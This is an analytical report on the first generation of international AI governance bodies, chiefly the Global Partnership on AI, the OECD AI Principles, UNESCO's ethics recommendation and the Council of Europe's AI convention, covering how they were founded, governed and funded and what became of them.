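# What happened to the first generation of international AI partnerships

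## What the first international AI bodies were and how to judge them

Between 2018 and 2021, governments set up a first generation of international bodies on artificial intelligence. Some were committees inside existing organisations and others were looser partnerships. They covered subjects including ethics, human rights, health, defence and trade. The best known was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which fourteen countries and the European Union launched in June 2020. Its Canadian and French sponsors had wanted a one-stop shop for AI policy analysis, modelled on the UN's climate panel, according to *A new institution for governing AI?*, a 2024 retrospective from the Washington think tank Brookings. In 2024, GPAI's members folded it into the AI work of the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that had housed its staff from the start.

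Most of the texts that governments now work from came from less noticed committees. An OECD expert group did the preparatory work for the OECD Principles, a non-binding Recommendation on AI adopted in May 2019. A month later, the G20 group of large economies based its own principles on them. A group of 24 experts at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, drafted the ethics recommendation that 193 states adopted in November 2021. A committee at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, did the preparatory work for the first binding treaty on AI. None of the three committees still exists.

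Governments are again building international AI bodies. Since 2024, national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, have worked together through an international network. Like the designers of the first generation, the network's designers must decide who employs its staff, who pays, and what happens when a founding government loses interest.

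### How states cooperate

States found a treaty organisation by signing and ratifying an agreement that gives it its own legal existence, permanent staff, regular dues and settled rules for making decisions. The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe all rest on such agreements. Nobody founded a treaty organisation for AI in these years. Doing so takes a long time, and governments would have had to commit money well before they knew what they would get for it.

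A committee inside a treaty organisation needs much less. The parent's governing body passes a decision and writes terms of reference, and the committee uses existing staff and budgets. Ministers at the Council of Europe created its first AI committee, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), under Article 17 of the organisation's statute. They gave the committee from 11 September 2019 until 31 December 2021 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Such end dates are routine. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) gives the body that now does this work a two-year mandate, to the end of 2027.

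Committees also differ in who sits on them, and UNESCO used independent experts first and then government delegates. Its Director-General appointed the 24 experts in March 2020, with a balance between regions, and they wrote a first draft. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records 102 member states at the intergovernmental meeting that worked from the draft. The United States, then not a member of UNESCO, attended as an observer. The second stage is slow, but it probably explains why so many governments were ready to adopt the result.

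Governments create an informal partnership by announcing it and setting out its terms in non-binding documents rather than a treaty. They borrow an existing organisation to employ and house its staff, an arrangement called a hosted secretariat. The Global Partnership's secretariat sat at the OECD under a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD. This let the partnership start quickly, but the memorandum was temporary. In the concept note for its merger, GPAI (2024) recorded that the memorandum was due to end in December 2023, that members could not agree on a new one, and that a six-month extension would expire on 30 June 2024. After that date, the staff of a partnership that had nearly doubled its membership would have no agreed home. The documents that settled the matter were also non-binding instruments, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written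 procedure* (2024), and all the EU's governments voted to approve them.

A summit series has even less structure. Leaders or ministers meet, issue a declaration and pass the chair to the next host, with no permanent staff to follow up. The G7 group of large democracies works this way, as do the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and reached New Delhi in February 2026. Summits have lasting effects mainly when an organization with permanent staff takes up the work. For example, Brookings traces the OECD Principles to G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017.

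Political scientists call the whole arrangement a regime complex, a set of overlapping international bodies on one subject with none in charge of the others. Brookings considers this a strength, despite some incoherence, because a network is more agile than a single institution and harder for one interest to capture. But overlap also lets governments and experts turn away from a body that disappoints them. Brookings describes this happening to the Global Partnership, as experts who wanted practical results moved to the OECD's own network.

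### Recommendations and conventions

A recommendation is soft law, meaning that states accept it publicly but are not legally bound by it. In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, asked for a text on AI ethics "in the form of a recommendation", according to the preamble of the finished document. Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, explained in Global Issues' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) that states would apply the text at their own level and that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly on their progress. Reporting could be awkward for a government that had ignored the recommendation.

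On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe's ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September. By signing, a state declares that it intends to join. It takes on the full obligations only once it has ratified the treaty, usually with its parliament's approval, and the treaty has entered into force. The treaty enters into force a little over three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states.

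In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, and three must come from Council of Europe member states because the EU is not one. A waiting period follows the last required ratification, so the convention cannot bind anyone before 2027. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* presents it as the first international treaty in the field with legal force, but although the text is designed to be binding, it has not yet taken effect.

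UNESCO's recommendation took two years to go from mandate to adoption by 193 states. The Council of Europe's treaty took five years from the first committee to the opening for signature, and two years later it had one ratification. Binding agreements take longer and attract fewer members, at least at first. They may not change more behaviour in the end, since legislators can copy from a recommendation as easily as from a treaty.

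### The bodies and their fates

This report classifies each body by what became of it, using one of five terms. A *continuing* body still works under its own mandate. A *converted* body was replaced by a planned successor. An *absorbed* body merged into another body, a *dormant* body exists but does nothing, and a *closed* body has formally ended.

| Body | Founded | Parent or host | Task | Fate, December 2026 |
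|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD expert group on AI | 2018 | OECD | Propose the content of AI principles | Closed in 2019, task done |
| Focus Group on AI for Health | 2018 | International Telecommunication Union, with the World Health Organization | Develop ways to assess medical AI | Converted in 2023 into a joint UN initiative |
| Ad Hoc Committee on AI (CAHAI) | 2019 | Council of Europe | Study the feasibility and content of a legal framework | Converted in 2022 and again in 2026 |
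| OECD Network of Experts on AI | 2020 | OECD | Advise on classifying AI and applying the OECD Principles | Converted in 2024 into an expert community shared with the Global Partnership |
| OECD AI Policy Observatory | 2020 | OECD | Collect and publish data on AI policy | Continuing |
| Ad Hoc Expert Group on AI ethics | 2020 | UNESCO | Draft the ethics recommendation | Closed, draft delivered in 2020 |
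| Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | Secretariat at the OECD; expert centres in Montreal and Paris, later Tokyo | Turn AI principles into practice through expert projects | Absorbed in 2024, name kept |
| AI Partnership for Defense | 2020 | US Department of Defense | Discuss ethical principles for military AI | Uncertain; host office merged into another in 2022 |
| EU–US Trade and Technology Council | 2021 | European Union and United States jointly | Coordinate trade and technology policy, including AI | Apparently dormant; ministers last met in April 2024 |

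Most of the hosts and tasks in the middle rows match the survey of intergovernmental initiatives in the AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly report on AI, which described these bodies within months of their founding. The last two fates are the least certain, because a partnership without a treaty or a fixed term can stop meeting without anyone announcing it.

The Global Partnership is the hardest case to classify, but "absorbed" fits better than "converted". Its secretariat, financial regulations and rules of procedure now belong to the OECD, so it can hire, spend and publish only under another organisation's rules and has lost most of what made it separate. The OECD (2024) announced that the two were "joining forces", while the Government of Slovenia, a founding member, reported more bluntly in *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) that the partnership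 "has merged" with the OECD. The case for "converted" is that members planned the change, kept the name and won equal standing for countries outside the OECD, and that the partnership is still active. The OECD's page *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists 46 countries and the European Union as members and records a ministerial council in New Delhi in February 2026. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, includes the partnership's name among its keywords.

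The Council of Europe's transition was more orderly. A Committee on Artificial Intelligence replaced CAHAI, negotiated the convention and worked until the end of 2025. A steering committee on new digital technologies took over its AI work on 1 January 2026, under a decision announced in the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*. The new committee met in April and October 2026. The Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)* describes it as custodian of the convention until the treaty's parties have their own conference.

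Only the OECD's observatory is clearly continuing, and it provides information rather than a place for governments to negotiate. Its staff posted *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* on its site in December 2026.

### Survival, output and influence

Counting what happened to the bodies measures survival, meaning whether a body still exists and does anything. Its meetings, staff and publications are usually enough to show this. Output is what the body made, such as reports, software tools or draft treaties, compared with what its founders asked it to make. Influence means that a law, standard or budget demonstrably drew on that output. Evidence of influence could be a citation, copied wording or testimony from the people who wrote the law. Similar ideas appearing at about the same time would not count.

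The OECD Principles pass this test because governments' use of the OECD's words in another body's founding rules is documented. GPAI's concept note states that every member had either adhered to the OECD Recommendation or accepted principles "drawn verbatim therefrom" in the partnership's terms of reference.

The Council of Europe convention does not pass the test yet. On ratifying it, the EU declared that it would carry out the treaty's obligations regarding private companies through its own AI Act. But the Act dates from June 2024, less than a month after ministers adopted the convention, and EU legislators had been working on it since 2021. The EU was matching a new treaty to a law it already had, and any influence may well have run from the law to the treaty.

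UNESCO's recommendation falls in between. In 2023 UNESCO followed it with a method for assessing how ready a country is for AI, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists beside the recommendation. UNESCO and India's technology ministry published an assessment of India at the New Delhi summit in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A large government therefore took part in UNESCO's follow-up work, which is more than most international reports achieve. But an assessment is not a law or a budget, and its influence would depend on what India changed afterwards.

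The test is strict and will miss some influence. Officials borrow ideas without citing them, and people who sat on an expert group carry its arguments back to their ministries, so finding no paper trail is weaker evidence than finding one. The existing accounts come largely from participants or the organisations themselves, who have reasons to find influence.

The measures can give opposite results. The Global Partnership grew from 15 members to 29 between 2020 and 2024, and anyone judging by survival in 2023 would have called it a success. Brookings calls that growth the partnership's most demonstrable achievement, but in the same article blames confusion over its mission for "a dearth of useful outputs". The two Council of Europe committees ended in the same period or soon after. According to the Council's *Former committees*, the first ended because it had fulfilled its mandate, and the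 second because it had completed the treaty and a method for assessing the risks of AI systems. Neither verdict is neutral, since Brookings was arguing for the partnership's merger with the OECD and the Council of Europe was judging its own work. The Council's claim is easier to check, because the text of the treaty exists and 21 governments and institutions have signed it.

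## 2016 to 2019: A proposed world panel on AI and the OECD Principles

Japan brought AI governance to the G7. The group's ministers for information and communications technology met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, their first such meeting in 21 years. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese minister who chaired the meeting, presented eight principles for developing AI, including human control over AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy, The Japan Times (2016) reported. At the closing press conference, she said the G7 should work with the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union and others to assess AI's effects and write principles for its development, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Joint Press Conference* (2016).

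The ministers as a group agreed to much less. In their joint declaration (G7 2016), they mentioned AI once, in a list of emerging technologies that included 5G and robotics, and promised to encourage research on all of them. They proposed no new body and left any follow-up to later presidencies. Brookings treats Takamatsu as the first proposal for the international governance of AI, which accurately describes Takaichi's proposal but overstates what the other ministers agreed to.

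Italy chaired the G7 in 2017, and the group's leaders first discussed AI at Taormina that May, according to the University of Toronto's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020). Canada held the presidency in 2018 and France in 2019. Brookings dates the Canadian and French presidencies a year too early, but the statement on AI that G7 innovation ministers agreed in Montreal on 27 and 28 March 2018 refers to Italy's 2017 presidency (G7, 2018).

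Canada and France proposed a new body ten weeks later, just before the leaders' summit at Charlevoix in Quebec. Their *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018), dated 7 June, called for an international study group of government experts and recognised specialists from science, industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent staff. The group was to work independently. A task force would advise on its design by the end of the year.

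In December 2018 Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, and ministers from Canada and France announced the mandate of what they now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), which Trudeau's office published. The panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, keep track of work at the OECD, the G20 and the UN, and look for gaps. Possible themes included access to data, the future of work and the administration of justice. The panel's analysis was also meant to guide governments' AI policies, so one small body would assess knowledge, bring other initiatives together and advise on policy.

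### The climate panel as a model

The IPAI was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments an agreed account of climate science. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and it produces a full assessment every five to seven years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). The 2018 statement had already borrowed the IPCC's description of its own task almost word for word, replacing climate with AI. The study group was to analyse scientific, technical and socioeconomic information on AI.

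Governments commission each IPCC report. As the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains, a meeting of experts drafts an outline, and then the member governments decide whether to proceed and, if so, agree on the scope, timetable and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's scientific leadership chooses among them. Outside experts review the first draft, and then experts and governments review the second along with a draft summary for policymakers. At least two editors per chapter check that the authors have considered every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies.

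The IPCC does no new research for its reports. It assesses what others have found and states in standard terms how confident it is in each conclusion. Its latest complete assessment, the sixth, cited over 66,000 sources, according to the IPCC's fact sheet on literature (2024).

Governments then approve the summary line by line, with the scientists in the room to make sure each change fits the underlying report. They accept the much longer report without going through its wording. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), this procedure makes the summary clearer and the report more authoritative. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, based partly on observation of the IPCC's plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, found that approval also involves diplomacy, especially where a sentence touches on the climate negotiations. The bargaining is useful because a government that has agreed to every sentence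 of a summary will find it hard to dispute the science afterwards.

Parts of the IPCC's approach would have suited AI. Many of the IPAI's suggested themes, such as privacy and the future of work, had a published literature that scholars could assess. The IPCC's rules for review and for expressing uncertainty are not specific to climate.

Speed was a bigger problem. The IPCC's delays come mainly from its cycle of commissioning, drafting, review and approval. The cut-off for new papers matters less, since the sixth assessment admitted studies accepted for publication until one to three months before the final draft. An AI assessment begun in 2018 on the IPCC's schedule would have appeared between 2023 and 2025, after the release of ChatGPT had changed what governments wanted to know. Shorter special reports, which the IPCC also writes, would have helped.

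Companies also held much of the knowledge about AI. IPCC authors may use industry reports, but they must vouch for their quality and let reviewers see any cited material that is not widely available. Under those rules, an assessment could not use a company's confidential test results. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, argued that agreement on a new technology is hard when a few states have far more at stake than others, or when firms know far more than governments, and that both conditions hold for AI. They were writing about international rules, but the gap in knowledge would also have hampered a panel of assessors, which could summarise only the material it had access to.

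Canada and France's answer was to give industry experts seats on the panel. That might have brought in some company knowledge, but it would have blurred the division of labour the IPCC depends on, in which scientists write the reports and governments endorse them. The panel's published mandate included no step like the IPCC's line-by-line approval, so governments would have had no particular reason to stand by the findings. The IPCC also avoids telling governments what to do, whereas the IPAI was supposed to guide the responsible adoption of AI. Researchers can measure how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people, but they can't settle whether the police should use it by surveying the literature.

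### The OECD's text and the G20

The OECD was also working on AI at the time, with a narrower aim. Its director for science, technology and innovation, Andrew Wyckoff, had attended the Takamatsu meeting as an observer, according to *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting* (2016), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD held a forum on the future of AI in 2016 and a conference on AI policy in 2017. From 2018 to February 2019, an expert group worked out what a set of principles should contain. Leading AI firms sent representatives to the group, and Cihon and colleagues thought the firms took less interest in UN discussions.

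The OECD's member governments adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019. Its first half sets out five principles for trustworthy AI: inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The second half recommends national policies, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. The governments used an existing legal form. According to the preamble, they acted under Article 5(b) of the OECD's 1960 founding convention, and they had already used recommendations for privacy, cryptography and digital security.

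All 36 OECD members took part, including the United States under the Trump administration, and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania also endorsed the text. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, compiled that list in June 2019, just as the G20 agreed on AI principles derived from the OECD's. They noted that the G20 agreement brought in China and Russia, which are not OECD members.

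The G20 needed only weeks to adopt the principles because most of its members had already accepted the wording through the OECD. Of the 19 countries then in the group, 11 were OECD members and two more, Argentina and Brazil, had endorsed the Recommendation. The remaining six were China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and the text did not bind any of them. Japan, which had asked for international AI principles at Takamatsu three years earlier, held the G20 presidency when the group adopted them.

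### From Paris to Biarritz

On 15 May 2019 the G7's digital ministers discussed the proposed panel in Paris, in a meeting that also included Australia, Chile, India and New Zealand. According to the G7's *Chair's Summary*, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain, New Zealand, India and the European Union expressed interest in joining. The United States took part in the meeting but was not listed. The French presidency moved the talks to the sherpas, the officials who prepare summits for leaders.

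The next day Canada and France published a draft declaration for the panel. It listed ten shared values, including human rights, transparency, accountability and the protection of democratic institutions. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), the panel would formally launch at the Biarritz summit in August, with a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly meeting of experts.

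The launch did not take place. On 26 August the G7 leaders, joined by those of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa, wrote in the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019) that they "acknowledge" the initiative that Canada and France had proposed, which they now called the Global Partnership on AI. They mentioned it alongside "other related initiatives" and welcomed the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI.

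Later accounts of Biarritz contradict each other. Cihon and colleagues wrote that the G7 had rejected the panel because of an American veto. According to Byrd's report, Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, established the partnership that day. The leaders' text supports neither account, since they neither blocked the initiative nor created anything. On AI, they promised to "continue to explore ways" of sharing research and bringing initiatives together. Byrd's report scored every G7 member, including the United States, as having fully kept that promise by November 2020, probably because the promise required so little.

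### Why the United States objected, and why it joined

By January 2020 the United States was the only G7 country still outside the project. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED (2020) that the group might be "too heavy-handed" and discourage the use of AI. She also said it would duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of experts and a set of principles that she did not find too restrictive.

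The first objection was reasonable, since advice can end up in national law, but it looks weak because the partnership would have no power to regulate companies and its advice would bind no state. Brookings adds that Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the free-market American approach, at a time when their relations with Washington were strained. If that is right, American officials had understood the project well enough. The complaint about duplication was stronger, because the OECD was already doing the analysis, information sharing and policy guidance that the IPAI's mandate covered.

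Canada and France carried on without the United States. The other six G7 members and several more countries met every two weeks and hoped to launch the partnership in early 2020. However, the United States held the G7 presidency that year. On 28 May, the G7 science and technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership, with the United States as a member.

In Daily Excelsior's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that the US joined because democracies needed to set shared principles against China's misuse of the technology and because a year of negotiation had changed the group's scope. He said the American side had worked to make clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". A Wall Street Journal opinion article from the day before, preserved as the White House's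 *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), gave only the first reason. It cited reports that the Chinese Communist Party was using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the pandemic.

The United States publicly justified joining by pointing to China, but the partnership's change of scope probably mattered more. Cédric O, France's digital minister, raised the partnership's future with Kratsios in Washington in December 2019, and soon afterwards told WIRED that western countries needed common rules to avoid a Chinese model of AI. The United States still stayed out for months, though the pandemic may have given the argument more force by May. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) inferred that Washington feared leaving China too much influence within the group, an odd reading, since China was not one of the countries forming it.

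Brookings includes the change of name in its list of what the United States obtained, and links it to American membership because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. But the leaders were already using the new name at Biarritz, nine months before the United States joined. Canada and France may have changed it in the hope of persuading the United States to join, though Brookings is the only source for the motive.

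The OECD was also chosen as host before the United States joined. Macron announced in October 2019 that it would house the secretariat, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. This partly answered the complaint about duplication, and Brookings reports that the United States supported it. Brookings also credits Washington with suggesting that the partnership be based on the OECD Principles. The draft declaration of May 2019 had its own ten values, but the partnership's terms of reference adopted the OECD's wording.

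Like the United States, some large European countries wanted to limit the partnership's policy role. According to Brookings, they insisted from the start that governments would make AI policy in places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that the partnership should only help put it into practice. American membership therefore settled an existing argument among the founders.

The founding members may not have had to bargain over China's absence. The G7's records contain no Chinese expression of interest, and the draft declaration had asked participants to protect democratic values and institutions. Without China, the members could present themselves as a group of democracies, which suited Washington. But the partnership also lost most of its resemblance to the IPCC, whose approval sessions are open to all governments, and none of its reports could have the agreement of both leading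 AI powers.

Cihon and colleagues had described this kind of trade a few months earlier. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States then decided to leave. Canada and France likewise gave up much of what they had wanted the panel to do. In return, the United States joined. Many of the largest AI companies were based there, and a body studying AI would have struggled without it.

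### Why governments agreed on the text first

The non-binding status of the OECD Principles cannot alone explain why they and the panel fared differently, because Canada and France never proposed to found the panel by treaty. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that soft law is easier to negotiate and leaves states free to adjust when a subject is new and uncertain. Those advantages apply to both the Principles and the panel.

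Governments also disagreed little about values. The draft declaration and the OECD Principles both called for human rights, transparency, accountability and inclusion. The United States endorsed the OECD's text in the same month that it declined to express interest in the panel.

The two proposals carried different risks for governments. Officials could read the full Principles before agreeing to them, and little more would happen afterward without their consent. Joining the panel meant accepting in advance reports not yet written, by experts not yet appointed, and probably paying for some of them. This explanation fits Parker's remarks, in which she was content with principles she could read but objected to what the group "could be".

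The OECD also already had a council with the power to adopt recommendations, staff to support the experts, and the United States as a full member. Canada and France had to design a body from scratch, and other governments could see that the two countries meant to lead it.

The OECD's expert group and the Canadian and French proposal both date from 2018. From then, the OECD Principles took about a year and the partnership about two. Part of that gap depends on the starting date, because the OECD had been holding meetings on AI since 2016. Its experts therefore began with two years of preparation, while the panel's sponsors announced their body before negotiating its purpose.

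## 2020: How the Global Partnership on AI was organised and paid for

The Global Partnership began on 15 June 2020 with a short statement by Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The founders promised in GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to bring together experts from industry, civil society, governments and universities in four working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The experts would also study how AI could help countries respond to the pandemic. The OECD would house a secretariat in Paris, and two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris, would support the experts.

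The founders had not finished the practical arrangements by then. The OECD (2020) announced the same day that it would settle the terms of its role as host "in the coming days". The research policy news site Science|Business reported in *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* that Canada had committed up to C$15 million over five years and that the other 14 members had yet to reveal their commitments. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded a research institute in Quebec, agreed to co-chair the group on responsible AI.

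### Governments, experts and their staff

GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes how the partnership worked in its second year. The members revised the rules in Tokyo in November 2022, and GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) details the new rules.

Governments had the final say through the Council, where every member had a seat. Under the 2022 terms, ministers or their deputies met once a year to admit new members and choose themes. Officials met three times a year as the Executive Council, which approved projects, appointed experts and agreed the budget. If any member objected to a decision, the Council voted, and the proposal needed a two-thirds majority. With 29 members voting, ten could block it. Membership created no legal obligations, and a government could leave by sending a letter.

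The Steering Committee was the only committee that governments and experts shared. In 2021 it had five government representatives and six from outside government, and it drew up work plans, established working groups and assessed countries that applied to join. The 2022 terms gave each side six seats, which ended the experts' majority, and moved the power to establish working groups and assess applicants to the Executive Council.

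The experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group, which had 100 to 150 members. They served as individuals for three-year terms and elected their own chair. Member governments nominated the early participants, and the partnership first accepted self-nominated experts in 2021, when it offered 15 places. Experts were unpaid. GPAI asked them for six to eight hours a month, or 7,200 to 14,400 hours a year for the whole group. That is roughly the work of four to nine full-time staff, spread over four working groups, so the projects depended heavily on paid staff elsewhere.

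The partnership had two sets of paid staff. The secretariat at the OECD served the governments. It organised Council meetings, wrote minutes and handled applications, but its coordinating role did not extend to the substance of the experts' work. The centres of expertise, later called expert support centres, served the experts. The Montreal centre, known by its French initials CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, run by Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, supported the other two groups. The centres also hired contractors, accepted money for projects and organised the election of the experts' chair.

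Brookings argues that this structure gave outsiders, including the OECD, no clear way to contribute meaningfully, though the rules gave the OECD more access than that suggests. As a permanent observer, it could attend every meeting and speak on agenda items, and the 2022 terms invited it into each working group so that the experts would not duplicate its work. But the OECD could not approve projects or direct the centres' staff, and the partnership had to state in every publication that it was separate from the OECD.

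Another weak point was that only Canada and France signed the hosting agreement, although the secretariat worked for all the members.

### From proposal to publication

If experts in the data governance group had wanted to test privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data without exposing it, their project would have gone through these steps under the 2022 terms.

| Step | Who started it or carried it out | Who could change or stop it |
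|---|---|---|
| Choosing the year's themes | The experts suggested themes, and the government due to chair the Council next proposed a list | The Executive Council, then ministers |
| Proposing the project | The working group | The Steering Committee, which built the yearly work plan and had to consult the group about changes |
| Approving the work plan | The Executive Council | A third or more of the members, if it came to a vote |
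| Finding money and staff | A support centre, with contributions from governments or outside donors | Any one member, if an outside partner offered significant support |
| Doing the research | At least three project leads, chosen by the working group | The Steering Committee and Executive Council could comment on drafts |
| Signing off the result | All the project leads | Any project lead, by withholding approval |
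| Publishing it | The working group, after a review by all the experts | Ministers could discuss the result but did not vote on its text |

The yearly calendar made it hard to take up a new subject quickly. Ministers met in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two centres held a workshop on generative AI in September 2023, where experts and officials listed possible projects. In December the members chose Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology in Tokyo as a third centre, to support work on the subject, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report*. But the rules allowed members to decide in writing within two weeks, so the calendar explains only part of the delay.

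The rule on outside support gave individual governments an unusual power. When a company, foundation or other partner offered significant money or help, the centre had to inform the Executive Council and Steering Committee in advance, and a single objection was enough to end the collaboration. Blocking the project itself took ten of the 29 members. The stated purpose of the rule was accountability, which was reasonable for a body that studied an industry and might take its money. But a government without the votes to defeat a project it disliked could still have deprived it of outside funds.

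Governments had much less control over what the experts wrote. They could comment on drafts, but only the project leads could approve a report, which then named the experts responsible for it. This was almost the reverse of the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The experts gained independence, but governments could ignore their reports. Ministers could issue a recommendation based on the experts' work, though the rules did not require them to respond to any particular finding.

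### Who paid

Canada and France wanted members quickly, and the partnership let governments expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. According to Brookings, some founders had not foreseen that it would need regular funding. In 2021 the partnership still described members' payments to the secretariat as mainly voluntary, and governments could also lend staff. Brookings reports that the uncertainty over funding led to frequent staff turnover and slowed the partnership's early work.

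Under the firmer 2022 terms, members were to fund the secretariat in equal shares, commit each year's money before that year began and agree a budget every three years. The payments were still legally voluntary, and the Executive Council could excuse a member from paying an equal share.

By June 2024 each member's contribution was EUR 54,000 a year, according to GPAI's concept note for the merger. If all 29 members had paid in full, the secretariat would have received EUR 1,566,000. This is a maximum, since neither the concept note nor the terms of reference lists the members that paid. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists both Senegal and the United States as members. They owed the same amount under the equal-shares rule, so some governments may well have asked for an exception. The secretariat probably received less in the early years, since the 15 founders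 would have raised only EUR 810,000 even at the later rate.

The centres had separate budgets, funded by their own governments. In September 2019 Canada's federal government promised the Montreal centre up to C$10 million over five years, according to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019). Quebec had already granted C$5 million to Montréal International, which works to attract international organisations to the city. The C$15 million that Science|Business attributed to the Canadian government therefore included Quebec's contribution as well as the federal one. It came to C$3 million a year, or about EUR 2 million, which is more than the secretariat could have collected from 29 members.

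France's spending is harder to establish. Science|Business reported the creation of the Paris centre but gave no cost, and because Inria is an existing public institute, its ordinary budget may have covered some of the expense. If Paris cost about as much as Montreal, the two centres and a fully funded secretariat would have had around EUR 5.6 million a year, or roughly US$6 million. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. By this rough estimate, the partnership may have had almost enough money overall, but two founding governments controlled most of it, and the shared part was the least secure.

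The Canadian funding also served Canadian aims. Under the 2019 announcement, the centre was to analyse ways to strengthen the country's capacity to commercialise and adopt AI, and to support the federal government's AI advisory council. Montréal International led the work of setting up the centre, according to CNW's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent*. The centre's first strategic plan, in 2021, included promoting Quebec's and Canada's expertise, and CEIMIA later reported that 56% of its projects involved experts or organisations from Quebec or elsewhere in Canada. Taxpayers could reasonably expect some local benefit. But the arrangement helps explain why other members felt, according to Brookings, that the two founders were in control, even though the Council's rules gave every government the same vote.

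Other governments had trouble paying for a larger role. Brookings says it is nearly impossible for one government to give money to another, which complicated funding for the working groups. CEIMIA's accounts show that it had still obtained more than C$7.7 million from outside sources by March 2024. Britain provided C$3.3 million for work on data justice and data trusts (arrangements for managing data on behalf of the people it concerns) and C$2.1 million for a database to support carbon neutrality. Singapore gave C$1.5 million for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies.

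CEIMIA could probably accept these grants more easily because it was a non-profit organisation rather than a government department. But its list of funders includes only two foreign governments, and all their money went to particular projects, some of which were CEIMIA's own rather than the partnership's. Such grants could pay for a database or a demonstration, but they did little to give other members a regular share in running the centres.

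The 2022 terms provided for a common pool of project seed money, which the secretariat would manage under OECD rules. This would have let governments pay an international organisation instead of a Canadian or French one. But the pool could not operate until the Executive Council had written procedures for it, and the centres would still have depended on their own governments for running costs.

### Two readings of the mandate

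Brookings reports that many experts joined expecting to recommend policies and take part in international policymaking, a role the United States and some large European countries had been determined to deny the partnership. Brookings does not name the experts, but the partnership's documents show why each side could think it was right.

The experts could cite earlier descriptions of the project that gave it an advisory role. The French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* included a draft structure for the earlier panel, which asked participating countries to "consider and advance" the panel's observations and conclusions. At the 2019 G7 summit, France said the new body would have a long-term role in proposing guidelines for AI, according to Brookings. On launch day, Science|Business reported that the group would set ethical guidelines. In 2021 the partnership was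 still telling prospective experts that they would produce annual reports and "recommendations".

The founding statement supports the governments' reading. It describes the partnership's contribution as "scientific and technical work" and attributes "international AI policy leadership" to the OECD. The experts' findings were meant to strengthen the evidence for policy. The members had also asked for applied projects that would "bridge the gap between theory and practice", but the statement did not commit them to acting on the results.

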